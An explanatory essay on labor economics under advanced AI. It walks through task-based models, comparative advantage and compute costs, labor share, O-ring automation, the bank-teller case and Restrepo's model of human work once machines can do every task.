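# How long human work lasts once machines match most tasks

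## What would it mean for a human niche to last?

A human niche is a set of tasks that people still do after machines can do most others. Over the past two centuries, machines mostly took over one kind of work at a time, such as weaving cloth or connecting telephone calls, while other kinds grew. Artificial intelligence (AI) could reach most kinds of work within a short period. If machines come to do most tasks as well as people and more cheaply, which tasks would people keep, for how long, and at what pay?

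Forecasts about how long human niches will last are often about different things. One economist may predict that people will always find paid work and another that wages will shrink to nothing as a share of the economy, and both may be right. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) derives both results from a single model. Explaining how requires a few terms from economics and a clear definition of "last".

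### Tasks, jobs and advantage

A task is a single piece of work, and a job is a bundle of tasks. To produce a smartphone, the example in *Tasks at work* (Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo, 2025), someone or something must design it, make the chip and the battery, assemble the parts, check the quality, keep the inventory, and market and sell it. O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupations, lists 18,796 tasks across 1,016 occupations, or about 18 per job, by the count in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026). Machines rarely take over a whole job. Anthropic, the AI company that makes Claude, modeled the US economy in 2030 in *Scenarios for our Economic Future*, which sorts a nurse's tasks into those that AI leaves unchanged, those it helps the nurse with, those it takes over, and new tasks it creates. New tasks are work that did not exist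 before a technology and that people do first.

In the standard task model, each task goes to the person or machine that can do it at the lowest cost. If a clerk earns $30 an hour and processes three forms an hour, each form costs $10, so a machine that can process one for $8 gets the task. A machine substitutes for a person's work if it lowers demand for that work, and complements it if it raises demand. The same machine can do both, for different people or different parts of one job. Acemoglu and colleagues measured the two effects across 500 groups of US workers between 1980 and 2016. A group that lost 10% of its tasks to automation saw its wages fall 12% relative to other groups, and its hours per person fall 8.2%. A group that gained 10% in new tasks saw relative wages rise 8.5% and hours rise 26%. These figures compare groups, so they don't show how much technology raised or lowered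 pay overall.

The term "comparative advantage" causes the most confusion. Suppose one hour of compute (the computing capacity that runs AI, which is limited at any moment but growing) can draft 12 contracts or answer 24 letters, while a person can draft one contract or answer six letters in an hour. The machine has an absolute advantage in both tasks because it produces more of each in the same time. But in the time it takes each of them to answer one letter, the machine could draft half a contract and the person only a sixth of one. This forgone work is the opportunity cost of answering the letter. The producer with the lower opportunity cost has the comparative advantage, so here the person has it in letters.

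The person's hour is also worth more than the one contract they could draft in it. If they answer six letters instead, they free a quarter of an hour of compute, which can draft three contracts, so the firm gains by paying them anything up to the value of three contracts. Noah Smith, who writes the economics blog Noahpinion, stresses that falling chip and energy costs do not change this by themselves, because the argument depends on what else the compute could do, not on its physical cost. But if the firm has no more contracts to draft, the quarter hour of compute that the person saves is worth only the electricity.

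### Three thresholds

A machine may be able to do a task years before it does the task more cheaply than a person, and firms may then take years more to hand it over. People who say AI "can do" a job often switch between these three thresholds.

Restrepo uses AGI, or artificial general intelligence, to mean a technology that can do every economically valuable task given enough compute, whether or not doing so is worth the cost. AGI would therefore cross the capability threshold for every such task but might still leave many of them to people. The gap between what AI can do and what people use it for is already wide. In computer and mathematical occupations, a 2026 labor market study from Anthropic put the share of tasks that a language model could in theory make at least twice as fast at 94%, and the share for which people were using Claude at work at 33%. Part of the gap comes from how the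 study measured use: it counted only Claude and gave half weight to uses in which a person stays involved. Doubling someone's speed is also much easier than replacing them. Still, some of the gap clearly has causes other than ability. Outside raters judged that a language model could speed up the authorizing of drug refills, but the researchers had seen nobody use Claude for it. They suggest that the general reasons for such gaps include legal limits, special software and human verification.

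For cost, *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) gives a usable rule. Take a task that occupies a person for one hour at wage *w*. The AI method needs some compute, including the cost of failed attempts, plus *v* hours of a person's time to review and correct the result. A firm gives the task to AI when

compute cost + *v* × *w* ≤ *w*.

Suppose a task takes a person an hour at a wage of $40. If AI can do it with $20 of compute and fifteen minutes of human review, the AI method costs $30, so the task goes to AI. If compute doubles in price, the AI method costs $50 and the task goes back to the person. If review takes a full hour, the task stays with the person at any compute price, because review alone costs $40.

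The wage is on both sides of the rule, so a collapse in pay can preserve a niche's headcount. If the wage falls from $40 to $20 and nothing else changes, the AI method now costs $25 and the person keeps the task.

The cost threshold is harder to cross than demonstrations suggest because, as Li and colleagues point out, going from good to near-perfect accuracy can cost orders of magnitude more than getting to good. Firms will then often automate part of a task and keep a person for the rest. Li and colleagues estimated this for computer vision, software that interprets images, across 420 tasks in 263 occupations. For a firm paying for its own system, only about 11% of the pay attached to those tasks was worth automating. This figure should not be generalized, because it covers one kind of AI and the study found that it rises sharply when many firms share one system and split the development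 cost, which is how companies now sell most AI.

Finally, the rule above assumes that a business has already paid to fit AI into its work. If it hasn't, the expected savings must cover that cost too. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) reports on 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Claude. The most valuable uses often required the companies to reorganize roles and workplaces, which takes longer than buying software. Interviewees described few layoffs but less hiring. A niche may therefore start to shrink while everyone already in it keeps their job, and a count of layoffs would miss this. These companies had already adopted AI, so the lag is presumably longer elsewhere.

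### Four measures of lasting

Suppose firms have crossed all three thresholds for most work, and a human niche remains. We can judge how well it is holding up in at least four ways.

The simplest measure is employment, the number of people working in the niche or in the whole economy. The second is real pay, which is wages adjusted for the average change in consumer prices. A separate measure is pay against the cost of living, or whether a wage covers housing, food, energy and other necessities. The wage that just covers them is the subsistence wage. The last measure is the labor share, the fraction of national income that goes to pay for work. The rest goes to owners of capital such as buildings, machines and compute.

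One identity links three of these. The labor share equals the number of workers times their average pay, divided by total output. Pay per worker therefore equals the labor share times output per worker, so pay can rise while the share falls if output per worker grows faster than the share shrinks. The table shows an invented economy in which the number of workers never changes. Output per worker doubles every ten years. Pay climbs toward a ceiling of $100,000, closing half the remaining gap every twenty years. The price of necessities relative to other goods rises by half every twenty years, perhaps because data centers compete with households for land and power. All amounts are in constant dollars.

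| Year | Output per worker | Pay per worker | Labor share | Cost of necessities | Pay ÷ necessities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100,000 | $60,000 | 60% | $30,000 | 2.0 |
| 20 | $400,000 | $80,000 | 20% | $45,000 | 1.8 |
| 40 | $1,600,000 | $90,000 | 5.6% | $67,500 | 1.3 |
| 60 | $6,400,000 | $95,000 | 1.5% | $101,250 | 0.9 |
| 80 | $25,600,000 | $97,500 | 0.4% | $151,875 | 0.6 |

After eighty years, everybody still has a job and real pay is up by more than 60%, but the labor share is close to zero. Wages stopped covering necessities somewhere between year 40 and year 60. Real pay can rise despite this because the average price index includes the purchases of people who own the machines and spend little of their income on rent and food. Without the assumption that necessities become more expensive, the last two columns look better for workers, but the labor share column stays the same.

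Current US data show a mild version of the split between pay and share. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), the labor share was 53.0% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947, while real hourly compensation rose 1.0% over the year. The share fell 1.6% over the same period, according to the bureau's *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026) series. Output per hour rose 2.1%, and subtracting the fall in share gives a pay rise of only about 0.5%. The other half point arises because the bureau adjusts pay for consumer prices, which rose more slowly than the prices businesses charged for their output. These figures do not show that AI caused the fall in share, which began long before.

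*Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) presents a model in which more AI can raise wages while shrinking labor's share of income. The outcome depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily firms swap workers for AI when relative costs change. More AI lowers labor's share when the elasticity is above 1, and raises wages when it is below 1/α, where α is the weight of ordinary capital in production. If α is one third, both happen when the elasticity is between 1 and 3.

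Autor and Kausik (2026) go further in *Resolving the automation paradox*. They show that for any given amount of capital per worker, some labor share maximizes wages, and they estimate that the share is above that level in the United States and eleven other rich countries. They also estimate that the falling share accounted for about 16% of US real wage growth between 1954 and 2019. The general point is sound, but the estimate is fragile. Its formula contains the logarithm of capital per hour of work, so the size of the effect, and possibly its direction, depends on whether one measures capital in dollars or thousands of dollars. The result also assumes competitive markets. Where the share falls because firms gain market power, Autor and Kausik expect wages to fall too. Their result doesn't justify optimism about a labor share near zero, because in their own proof, with capital per worker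 held fixed, a share of zero means a wage of zero. The favorable columns in the table depend on output growing enormously.

Employment can also change differently from the other three. If half the workers in a niche lose their jobs and the better-paid half stay, average real pay goes up. *On comparative advantage and AGI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the related point that comparative advantage alone does not guarantee a job for everyone who wants one, or pay above any particular level.

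### What protects a niche

*Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) instructs a language model to score a task as a human advantage on any of three grounds: a person does it more effectively, law or institutions require a person, or the work loses its value if AI performs it. (The paper calls all three "comparative advantage", though doing something more effectively is closer to an absolute advantage.) Two of these grounds should be split, because each covers protections that different events would end. The cost rule helps separate them, since each of the five resulting kinds of protection blocks it at a different point.

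Some tasks stay with people because machines cannot yet do them at any price. Anthropic's researchers give pruning trees and operating farm machinery as examples of work that language models cannot do. Only a technical advance would change this, and wage and employment data are little help in predicting one.

Machines could do other tasks, such as answering the letters in the example above, but these stay with people because compute is more valuable elsewhere. This protection weakens as compute becomes more plentiful or its more valuable uses run out.

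Human work may also last where buyers want a human to do it. The cost rule assumes that the person and the machine deliver the same result, but many people would say they do not for a live concert or a friend's company. A good or service that people value partly because a person provides it is called a human-intrinsic good. Cheaper compute does not directly weaken the protection this preference gives human workers, but a change in taste could remove it.

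A human may also have to check the machine's work, which is the *v* in the rule. Jobs that involve checking, correcting or taking responsibility for what a machine does are called oversight roles. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) describes such work at a company that uses AI unusually heavily. By August 2026, interactive AI agents at Anthropic worked six hours for every hour worked by employees. Even for non-technical staff, reading everything their agents produced would have taken half the working week, and human attention had become the limit on output. This makes checking valuable but also gives everyone a reason to reduce the need for it, and employees were already building tools to monitor the agents for them.

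Last, the law may require a firm to use a person even when a machine is cheaper. A legislature can end such a protection with one vote, or keep it for decades after every other reason for using a person has gone. People can easily mistake a legal requirement for a technical limit. The Anthropic study lists pruning trees and representing clients in court among the tasks that remain beyond AI's reach. The obstacle to pruning is physical, but the obstacle in court is at least partly a rule about who may represent a client, which better models will not change.

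## Why does automating part of a job often raise demand for the rest?

The cost rule predicts which tasks go to AI, but not what happens to people who lose most of their tasks. In May 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, suggested that if AI takes over 90% of a job, people will do the other 10%, which can grow to fill their day. The economist Joshua Gans, in *The Last Ten Per Cent*, applies this idea to a lawyer who no longer has to review routine documents. The lawyer may give better advice at a lower price and attract more clients, or there may be less legal work to do and fewer lawyers doing it. Bank tellers experienced both outcomes, one after the other.

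### When automation lowers wages

The task model that Daron Acemoglu of MIT and Pascual Restrepo of Yale developed starts from a simple form of the cost rule. A worker earns *w* an hour and completes *a* units of a task in that time. A machine rents for *r* an hour and completes *b* units. The task goes to the machine if

*r* / *b* < *w* / *a*.

Machines do every task in the economy for which *b* / *a*, the machine's productivity relative to the person's, is above the cutoff *r* / *w*, and people do the rest. Automation means that *b* rises enough for some of the people's tasks to cross the cutoff.

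When machines take over some tasks, demand falls for the people who did them. This is the displacement effect. But automation also makes production cheaper, so people can buy more of everything, including things that still need human work. This is the productivity effect. Acemoglu and Restrepo add a reinstatement effect, which raises demand for workers when technology creates new tasks.

Automation can lower wages if it saves too little. Suppose an economy has 100 tasks and buyers always spend the same amount on each. People do 60 and machines do 40, so the labor share is 60%. Machines then take over six of the people's tasks, cutting the labor share by a tenth, to 54%. Pay per worker equals the labor share times output per worker, so output per worker has to rise by more than about 11% for pay to go up. But those six tasks made up only 6% of costs. If machines do them 30% more cheaply, output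 per worker rises by about 2% at most, and pay falls by 8% or slightly more.

Machines that are only a little cheaper than people hurt workers most, because they displace as many workers as much better machines would but make the economy hardly any richer.

The loss can be temporary. If firms keep adding machines until an extra one earns what it did at the start, output keeps growing, and in this example pay ends up about 4% higher than before the automation. The labor share stays at 54%.

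That recovery assumes that anyone can do any of the remaining tasks, which isn't true. In Acemoglu and colleagues' fuller version, a group of workers that loses its tasks has to compete for other groups' tasks, which lowers those groups' pay too. Better tools can also lower pay. For example, a better drill makes drillers more productive, but their pay can fall if customers don't want many more holes. In Acemoglu and colleagues' US data for 1980 to 2016, the tasks that each group lost to automation and gained through new work account for 67% to 84% of the changes in relative pay between groups.

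The cost rule can also lead firms to automate when the economy gains nothing from it. Suppose a worker earns $30 an hour in a job protected by a union, and would earn $20 in the next best job. A machine that does the same work for $25 an hour saves the firm $5. But the economy has spent $25 to free up time worth $20 elsewhere. Economists call the extra $10 in the worker's pay a rent. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2024), in *Automation and Rent Dissipation*, find that firms target high-rent jobs for automation, and estimate that this targeting offset 60% to 90% of the productivity gains from automation in the United States since 1980. If they are right, the productivity effect that is supposed to compensate workers has been weak for decades.

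### When the tasks in a job depend on each other

These calculations treat a job as a list of tasks that firms can automate one at a time. But in many jobs, a mistake in one task ruins the others. The economist Michael Kremer modeled this in 1993 and named the model after the O-ring, the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) applies his idea to machines. In its model, a job's output is the qualities of all its tasks multiplied together, and the worker divides a fixed amount of time among them.

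Suppose a job has two tasks, the quality of each equals the hours the worker spends on it, and output is the product of the two qualities. Eight hours split evenly give an output of 4 × 4 = 16. If a machine then does the first task at quality 5, the worker can spend all eight hours on the second, and output rises to 5 × 8 = 40. Had the worker still spent only four hours on the second task, output would have been 20, so the machine's better work accounts for only 4 of the 24 units gained. The other 20 come from the worker's extra hours on the second task, which Gans and Goldfarb call the focus mechanism.

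The machine could even be worse than the worker. Any quality above 2 would raise output, because 2 × 8 is already 16. The essay *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs*, from the aleximas newsletter, sets out the general case. If a worker has *h* hours and *n* tasks, and machines take over *k* of them at quality *θ*, then output rises when

*θ* > (*h* / *n*) × ((*n* − *k*) / *n*)^((*n* − *k*) / *k*).

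Here *h* / *n* is the quality the worker reached before, and the factor after it is always below 1. In a ten-task job, a machine that takes over one task needs only 39% of the worker's old quality. Machines that take over nine, as in Amodei's remark, need 77%. If the machines doing those nine tasks match the old quality exactly, output rises tenfold, because the worker spends ten times as long on the remaining task.

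The tenfold figure depends on quality continuing to rise in proportion to hours. A lawyer who spends ten times as long on a client's strategy does not produce a strategy ten times as good. In the two-task example, suppose the quality of the second task can't rise above 5. Output is then 25 and the worker has three idle hours, so the firm needs either more customers or fewer workers.

The focus mechanism also makes the second task harder to automate. The worker used to do it at quality 4 and now does it at 8. Leaving cost aside, a machine now has to beat 8 to replace the worker on that task. The table shows what happens as machines get better at the second task while the first machine stays at quality 5.

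| Machine's quality at second task | Output with the worker | Output without the worker | What the worker adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| 3 | 40 | 15 | 25 |
| 5 | 40 | 25 | 15 |
| 7 | 40 | 35 | 5 |
| 9 | 40 | 45 | nothing |

The last column is the most a firm would pay to keep the worker. It was 16 before any automation and jumps to 40 when the machine takes the first task. It falls back below 16 once a machine can do the second task at quality 5, although the person still does that task much better. Output stays at 40 during this fall, so the firm's production figures don't show it. When the machine's quality passes 8, the firm makes more without the worker and the job ends.

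Wages make full automation worthwhile sooner. If the worker's pay is worth 15 units of output a day, the firm does equally well with or without them at quality 5. Gans similarly argues that once full automation becomes credible, the effect on wages is harder to predict, because the firm has an alternative to the worker even while the worker's contribution is growing.

Gans and Goldfarb argue that indices of AI exposure, which add up the share of a job's tasks that AI can help with, overstate job losses when tasks depend on each other. They also find that firms may adopt several tools at once even if the tools improve smoothly. The aleximas essay adds that firms have more reason to invest in automating a worker's last task. Suppose automating one more task costs $10 million. If the worker still has 19 other tasks, the firm spends the money and keeps paying the worker. If it was the worker's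 last task, the firm saves the whole salary. The essay concludes that truck drivers, whose job is mostly driving, are in more danger than management consultants, although consultants score higher on exposure. A reader commented below the essay that jobs with many connected tasks could therefore become more and more valuable and then vanish quickly, which is also the pattern in the table.

Higher output per worker does not guarantee more jobs, even while people keep the second task. If 40 workers can now produce the 1,600 units that used to take 100, all 100 keep their jobs only if customers buy at least two and a half times as much. If the price falls by 60%, in line with the labor in each unit, customers must then spend at least as much in total on the product as before. Economists call demand elastic when a price cut raises total spending. Demand for cloth was elastic for a long time in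 the 19th century, and weaving jobs grew although machines automated 98% of the labor in a yard of cloth, according to a column published by RIETI, a Japanese research institute.

Pay and employment can also move in opposite directions, depending on which tasks are left. Gans describes work by the economists David Autor and Neil Thompson on whether automation removes the expert or the routine part of a job. An accounting clerk whose routine bookkeeping is automated is left with exceptions and difficult clients. Fewer people can do that job, so it may pay more and employ fewer. If a machine takes the difficult part instead, more people qualify for what remains, so employment may rise while wages fall.

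The remaining tasks may not stay with people even when people are better at them. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) model work as a sequence of steps, in which AI can do several neighboring steps as one chain. Suppose a job has three steps. AI does the first and last for $1 each and the middle one for $12, while a person does the middle one for $10. Each unbroken run of AI steps also takes a person $4 worth of time to check. Giving the middle step to the person costs $1 + $4 + $10 + $1 + $4 = $20. Giving everything to AI costs $1 + $12 + $1 + $4 = $18, so AI gets the middle step even though a person does it for less. Demirer and colleagues find signs of this in data on how people use AI, where a step is more likely to go to AI when the steps next to it do. A human task in the middle of an automated process is therefore more likely to be automated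 than the same task at the edge of one.

### The bank tellers

Automated teller machines (ATMs) reached US banks in the 1970s, and banks installed them rapidly from the mid-1990s. They took over some of tellers' most common tasks, such as handing out cash and accepting deposits. The economist James Bessen (IMF, 2015) reports that the average urban branch needed 20 tellers in 1988 and 13 in 2004. But branches had become cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them, and the number of teller jobs did not fall. At 13 tellers a branch, banks needed 54% more branches to employ as many tellers as before.

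The number of tellers roughly doubled, from just under 300,000 in 1970 to about 600,000 in 2010, according to the University of Michigan's Ford School. The rise was probably not steady. Craig (1997), in *Where Have All the Tellers Gone*, a commentary for the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, noted that banking employment had dropped considerably over the previous decade while the industry grew strongly. ATMs were also not the only reason for the new branches, because the United States was loosening its limits on where banks could open them.

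Teller employment later fell. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 560,000 tellers in 2010 and projected 567,300 for 2020. Its current page, *Tellers*, lists 339,200 for 2025, 39% fewer than in 2010, and a projected 294,500 for 2035. The bureau had correctly predicted that online and mobile banking would reduce demand for tellers, but it still expected a slight rise in their number.

Phones affected tellers differently than ATMs did. Customers stopped coming in, and most of the tasks the ATM had left to tellers, such as answering questions and preparing money orders, depended on the visit. Tellers lost this work even though nobody had built a machine that did it better. Research from the Richmond Fed links the spike in branch closures to online and mobile banking, particularly at large banks. The O-ring model would miss this because it is about whether a machine can do the remaining task,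 and it assumes that someone still wants the product.

Teller employment began falling earlier than the usual story suggests. FRED's *Employed full time* series, which excludes part-time tellers, peaks at 342,000 in 2007, before most people had a smartphone, and falls to 235,000 by 2016. The financial crisis may have started the decline and mobile banking continued it. Teller employment peaked nearly four decades after the first ATMs, then fell by well over a third between 2010 and 2025. The bureau expects the next losses to come partly from ATMs that issue debit cards and from video kiosks that let one teller serve several branches. These machines take over work that earlier ATMs left to tellers.

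### Who gets the new tasks?

If machines eventually take over every old task, workers will depend on new ones. Evidence about new tasks comes mostly from job titles. The US Census Bureau keeps an index of titles and adds new ones when enough people report them. It added "artificial intelligence specialist" in 2000 and "cybersecurity analyst" in 2018. *What Makes New Work Different from More Work* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2026) matches the job descriptions that people wrote on census forms in 1940 and 1950, and on a large annual survey from 2011 to 2023, to the closest titles in the index. The matches show who held new kinds of jobs and what those jobs paid.

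Younger and more educated workers were more likely to do new work, even within the same occupation and industry. New work also paid more than comparable old work, and people who had done it continued to earn more later. Autor and colleagues attribute the higher pay to scarce expertise, since few people know how to do the job at first. The premium is smaller for older job titles, as more people learn the skills. They also trace some new work to specific increases in demand, such as factory building during the Second World War.

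New kinds of work appear slowly. Stone Center's *What makes new work different from more work* (2026), a summary of the same research, reports that 18% of US workers between 2011 and 2023 had jobs introduced since 1970. That comes to less than half a percentage point of employment a year. If AI took over a tenth of all work in a decade, new titles at that pace would make up for less than half of that loss. The count misses new tasks within old jobs, such as a nurse's work with new equipment, so the true rate is higher, though the count also includes titles that may be new names for old work. Whatever the true rate, it has not been enough lately to keep the labor share steady. Autor and colleagues estimate that the US share has fallen by about six percentage points since the early 2000s.

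New tasks preserve more work for people when machines take longer to learn them. In the economy of 100 tasks, suppose that each year two new tasks replace the two oldest. If machines need 30 years to learn a task, people do the 60 newest and machines do the 40 oldest. The labor share stays at 60% forever, even though machines eventually take over every task. If machines need only three years, people do just six tasks. To get them back to 60, the economy would have to create 20 new tasks a year. That would replace all of its work every five years, and each worker would have to switch to a new task every three years.

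The time it takes to automate a new task is probably shrinking. A cash machine can only do banking, and engineers had to design a different machine for each new job. A general AI system may pick up a new task from instructions or a few examples, and once one copy can do it, so can all the others. The early wage premium would then shrink too, because it depends on few workers knowing the task and on firms having no alternative to them.

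The reinstatement effect disappears if machines learn new tasks as fast as people do. Growiec (2021), in *Automation, Partial and Full*, points out that Acemoglu and Restrepo's result depends on the assumption that machines cannot do new tasks at first. In Growiec's own model, people gain from automation as long as at least one essential part of a task needs a human. Human work becomes scarcer relative to everything else, and labor's share of income climbs toward 100% until the shortage of people stops growth. Once machines can do every part, labor's share falls toward zero.

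People could still get some new tasks. Some could go to people because compute is more valuable elsewhere, even if AI learned the task first. Others might need a person for reasons unrelated to learning. Autor and colleagues separate job titles that come from new technology, such as "wind turbine erector", from titles that don't, such as "drama therapist" and "conference planner". Even if an AI system learned everything a drama therapist knows within a day of the title's first appearance, some patients would still want to see a person.

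## Does comparative advantage guarantee people work?

Comparative advantage guarantees that people could do something useful in an economy full of better machines, but not that anyone would pay them much for it. If dealing with people costs too much, they may not have jobs at all.

The optimistic argument is that people can still have work even if machines are better at everything. A producer that gives up fewer reports than another to teach a lesson must give up more lessons to write a report, so nobody can have the lower opportunity cost in everything. Noah Smith applies this to AI in Noahpinion's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*. He argues that AI needs compute, which human brains don't, and that however much compute the world has, its owners will use it where it earns the most and leave other work to people.

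Smith imagines a unit of compute that could produce $1,000 of value in an hour as a doctor or $2,000 as an electrical engineer. A human doctor produces $200 in the same hour. Using the compute for medicine means giving up $2,000 of engineering, so the human should see the patient even though the AI is five times better at it. Smith adds that many people already work on these terms. Somewhere in a rich country, someone is worse than you at every job skill and still earns a decent living, because your hours are limited.

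That worker has an advantage that people competing with AI may lack, because the supply of more skilled people is limited, while employers can buy more compute. Smith claims only that plentiful, well-paid jobs are possible, and he complains that many readers thought he was promising them.

### The price of compute caps the pay

Suppose an AI system can produce 1,000 reports or 100 lessons a day, and a person can produce five reports or four lessons. The system gives up ten reports for each lesson and the person gives up one and a quarter, so the person should teach.

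The system can teach four lessons in 4% of a day. If it rents for $50 a day, nobody will pay the person more than $2 for four lessons, because $2 of compute buys the same thing. The person would earn at most 25 cents writing reports instead, so specializing according to comparative advantage raises their maximum pay eightfold, to $2 a day. For them to earn $200 a day, the system would have to rent for $5,000 a day.

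The same arithmetic applies to Smith's doctor, whose appointment is worth a fifth as much as the AI's. The doctor can charge up to $200 if the compute for an AI appointment costs $1,000, but only up to $2 if it costs $10.

Two dollars might still be a good wage if reports and lessons became cheap enough. To find out, we need a model of the whole economy.

### People as extra compute

In Restrepo's model, the quantity of each kind of work *ω* that the economy completes is

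*X*(*ω*) = *L*(*ω*) + *Q*(*ω*) / *α*(*ω*).

*L* is the human labor that goes into the work and *Q* is the compute. *α* is the amount of compute that replaces one unit of human labor. In the example, *α* is 0.04 system-days for a person's day of teaching and 0.005 for a day of writing reports. A person's best job is the one with the highest *α*, because it frees the most compute.

Restrepo makes two main assumptions. The first, which is his definition of AGI, is that *α* eventually becomes finite for every kind of work and settles at a fixed value. The second is that total compute grows without limit. He counts energy as part of compute and assumes AI can control whatever machinery physical work needs. He also assumes machines can supply the human touch, though it makes *α* high. Finally, he assumes constant returns to scale, meaning that doubling the amount of every kind of work doubles output.

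If AI and people each specialize, the split can't last as compute grows, as Restrepo explains in *We Wont Be Missed*, the slides for his paper. Suppose AI bakes all the bread and people make all the wine. As compute grows, the supply of bread rises while the supply of wine stays the same. Wine eventually becomes so valuable that it becomes worth moving some compute from bread to wine. Comparative advantage doesn't require both sides to specialize, though that is the usual lesson drawn from David Ricardo, the 19th-century economist behind the theory. In his own two-country example, when one country is much larger than the other, it makes both goods, and its costs set the price.

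We can see this by adding more people and machines to the example. Suppose the economy has 100 people, and buyers want ten reports with every lesson, a combination we'll call a package.

| AI systems | Packages a day | Lessons by people | Lessons by machines | Daily pay per person, in packages | Labor share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44 | 44 | 0 | 0.44 | 100% |
| 2 | 222 | 222 | 0 | 0.44 | 20% |
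| 40 | 2,200 | 400 | 1,800 | 2 | 9% |
| 400 | 20,200 | 400 | 19,800 | 2 | 1% |

With two systems, the machines write reports, while people teach and write some reports. With more than four systems, 100 people can't teach enough lessons to go with all the reports, so machines have to teach too. The price of a lesson then equals the cost of having a machine teach it. Each person's pay rises from 0.44 packages to two and stays there, however many systems the economy adds.

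If a system rents for $50 a day, a package costs $1. The teacher, who earns $2 a day, can buy four and a half times as much as before AI, while the owners of the 400 systems receive 99% of all income. Whether the teacher can live on $2 a day depends on the prices of land and other things that compute can't easily make more of.

Restrepo shows that any economy meeting his assumptions ends up like this. If every kind of work is essential for growth, output approaches

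*Y* = *A* × (*Q* + *H*),

where *Q* is total compute, *H* is the compute that would replace everyone's work, and *A* is the output from one unit of compute. In the table, *A* is 50 packages per system-day, and *H* is 100 people times 0.04, or four systems. The whole population adds as much as four more machines would. Each person earns *A* times the compute they free, which is 50 × 0.04, or two packages. The labor share is *H* / (*Q* + *H*), and it approaches zero because *Q* keeps growing and *H* doesn't.

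### Work that nobody automates

Restrepo calls work a bottleneck if output can't grow forever unless the amount of that work or the value of an extra unit of it also grows forever. His examples include energy, logistics, science and national security. He calls work supplementary if the economy can keep growing while the amount of that work and the value of an extra unit of it both stay limited. He suggests arts and crafts, hospitality, customer support and the work of judges as examples, and perhaps his own work as an academic economist.

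If compute keeps growing and can do every kind of work, machines eventually do all bottleneck work, meaning work that output can't keep growing without. If machines never did one kind of bottleneck work, either output would stop growing, which can't happen under these conditions, or the value of that work would rise until somebody used compute for it. Only supplementary work, which growth doesn't depend on, can stay with people alone.

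Comparative advantage protects jobs more than pay. Suppose listeners always value a live song at three meals, however many meals there are, and a machine would need the compute behind five meals to perform one as well. Firms then never use machines to sing, and singers earn three meals a song forever. If listeners came to value a song at six meals, firms would start using machines and the price would settle at five. In this model, firms leave work to people only while it pays less than a machine would cost.

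Restrepo's theorem allows some supplementary work to stay with people. This is weaker than the claim Fortune (2026) attributed to him, that machines won't automate most human work. He describes the idea that much of today's work might stay with people as an "intriguing possibility".

The supplementary category may also be smaller than it looks. The economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin discussed the paper in a podcast episode, *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?* Benzell suggested counting work as supplementary if buyers can substitute between goods more easily than in the standard case, where they spend a fixed share of their income on each good. This test includes too much work.

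Suppose output is (√*a* + √*b*)², where *a* is machine work and *b* is human work. Buyers substitute between the two more easily here than in Benzell's dividing case. With *b* fixed at 1, when *a* is 100, output is 121 and a little more human work is worth 11 per unit. When *a* is 10,000, output is 10,201 and a little more human work is worth 101 per unit. The economy can grow without more human work, but the value of that work rises without limit, so machines eventually do it too. By Restrepo's definition, this work is a bottleneck. Work stays exclusively human only if its value stops rising as everything else becomes abundant.

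In *Discussion*, a comment on Restrepo's paper, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) doubt that compute could do all human work. The value of sport, for example, depends on people struggling and achieving. But they also show that the economy can take off while people still do some tasks, as long as machines can do a set of tasks that is enough to keep output growing. The labor share could then fall to zero even if machines are never able to do every job.

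### Would scarcity keep pushing up the price of compute?

Technologists often tell Noah Smith, who writes Noahpinion, that compute will become too cheap for comparative advantage to matter. Smith replies that AI will make society so prosperous that demand for AI's best uses will rise too, which will raise AI's opportunity cost "without limit".

Restrepo's model supports only half of this. The price of compute never falls to zero, but it settles at *A* instead of rising forever. In the table, a system-day is worth 50 packages whether the economy has 40 systems or 400. Total spending on compute rises tenfold because there is ten times as much compute.

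Smith writes that if income per person reaches $10 million, rich people won't think twice about paying $300 for a haircut. They may well be willing to, but if a robot can cut hair for $3, competition will push the price of an equally good haircut toward $3. Barbers could charge more than that only if customers insisted on a human.

Better technology could push the price of compute up, though. In an extension of Restrepo's model, compute also does scientific work, which makes all production more efficient. The level of technology, *Z*, multiplies both output and wages. In the long run, *Z* grows at the growth rate of compute divided by *β*, which measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If compute grows 30% a year and *β* is 3, technology and pay grow about 10% a year and output about 40%. The labor share still falls toward zero, but people's pay doubles about every seven years.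 The ceiling on wages therefore applies only in the simpler version of the model, where technology stands still.

In the extension, Restrepo also finds that an economy behind the scientific frontier should put extra compute into research first, which might delay the automation of other work.

### Gradual and sudden transitions

So far, the example has assumed that machines can already do both tasks. Before that point, how people fare depends on whether the economy needs more compute or better AI to reach it.

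Restrepo first considers a world in which AI can do the work but compute is too scarce to use it everywhere. Firms automate a worker's tasks one at a time, starting with those that need the least compute. Pay falls gradually while machines take over a task, and workers move to their other tasks. Firms automate the last task only when its pay has risen to the cost of the compute that would replace the worker. Nobody's pay drops suddenly, and total wages rise throughout.

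In the opposite case, compute is plentiful but nobody has worked out how AI can do a task. If machines in the economy with 40 systems can write reports but can't teach, the 100 people can teach only 400 lessons a day. Those lessons need only 4,000 reports, so 36 of the systems sit idle. Systems therefore earn no rent, and all income goes to the people, who receive four packages each. When a developer builds a system that can teach, output rises from 400 packages to 2,200, but pay immediately falls from four packages to two because people lose the premium they earned when only they could do a job everyone needed.

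Smith accepts that something like this could happen. He cites a model by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh in which wages partly collapse when machines take over the last human task. He also worries that comparative advantage could shift back and forth. If AI took over medicine for a decade and then became more valuable elsewhere, there might be few medical schools left to train new doctors.

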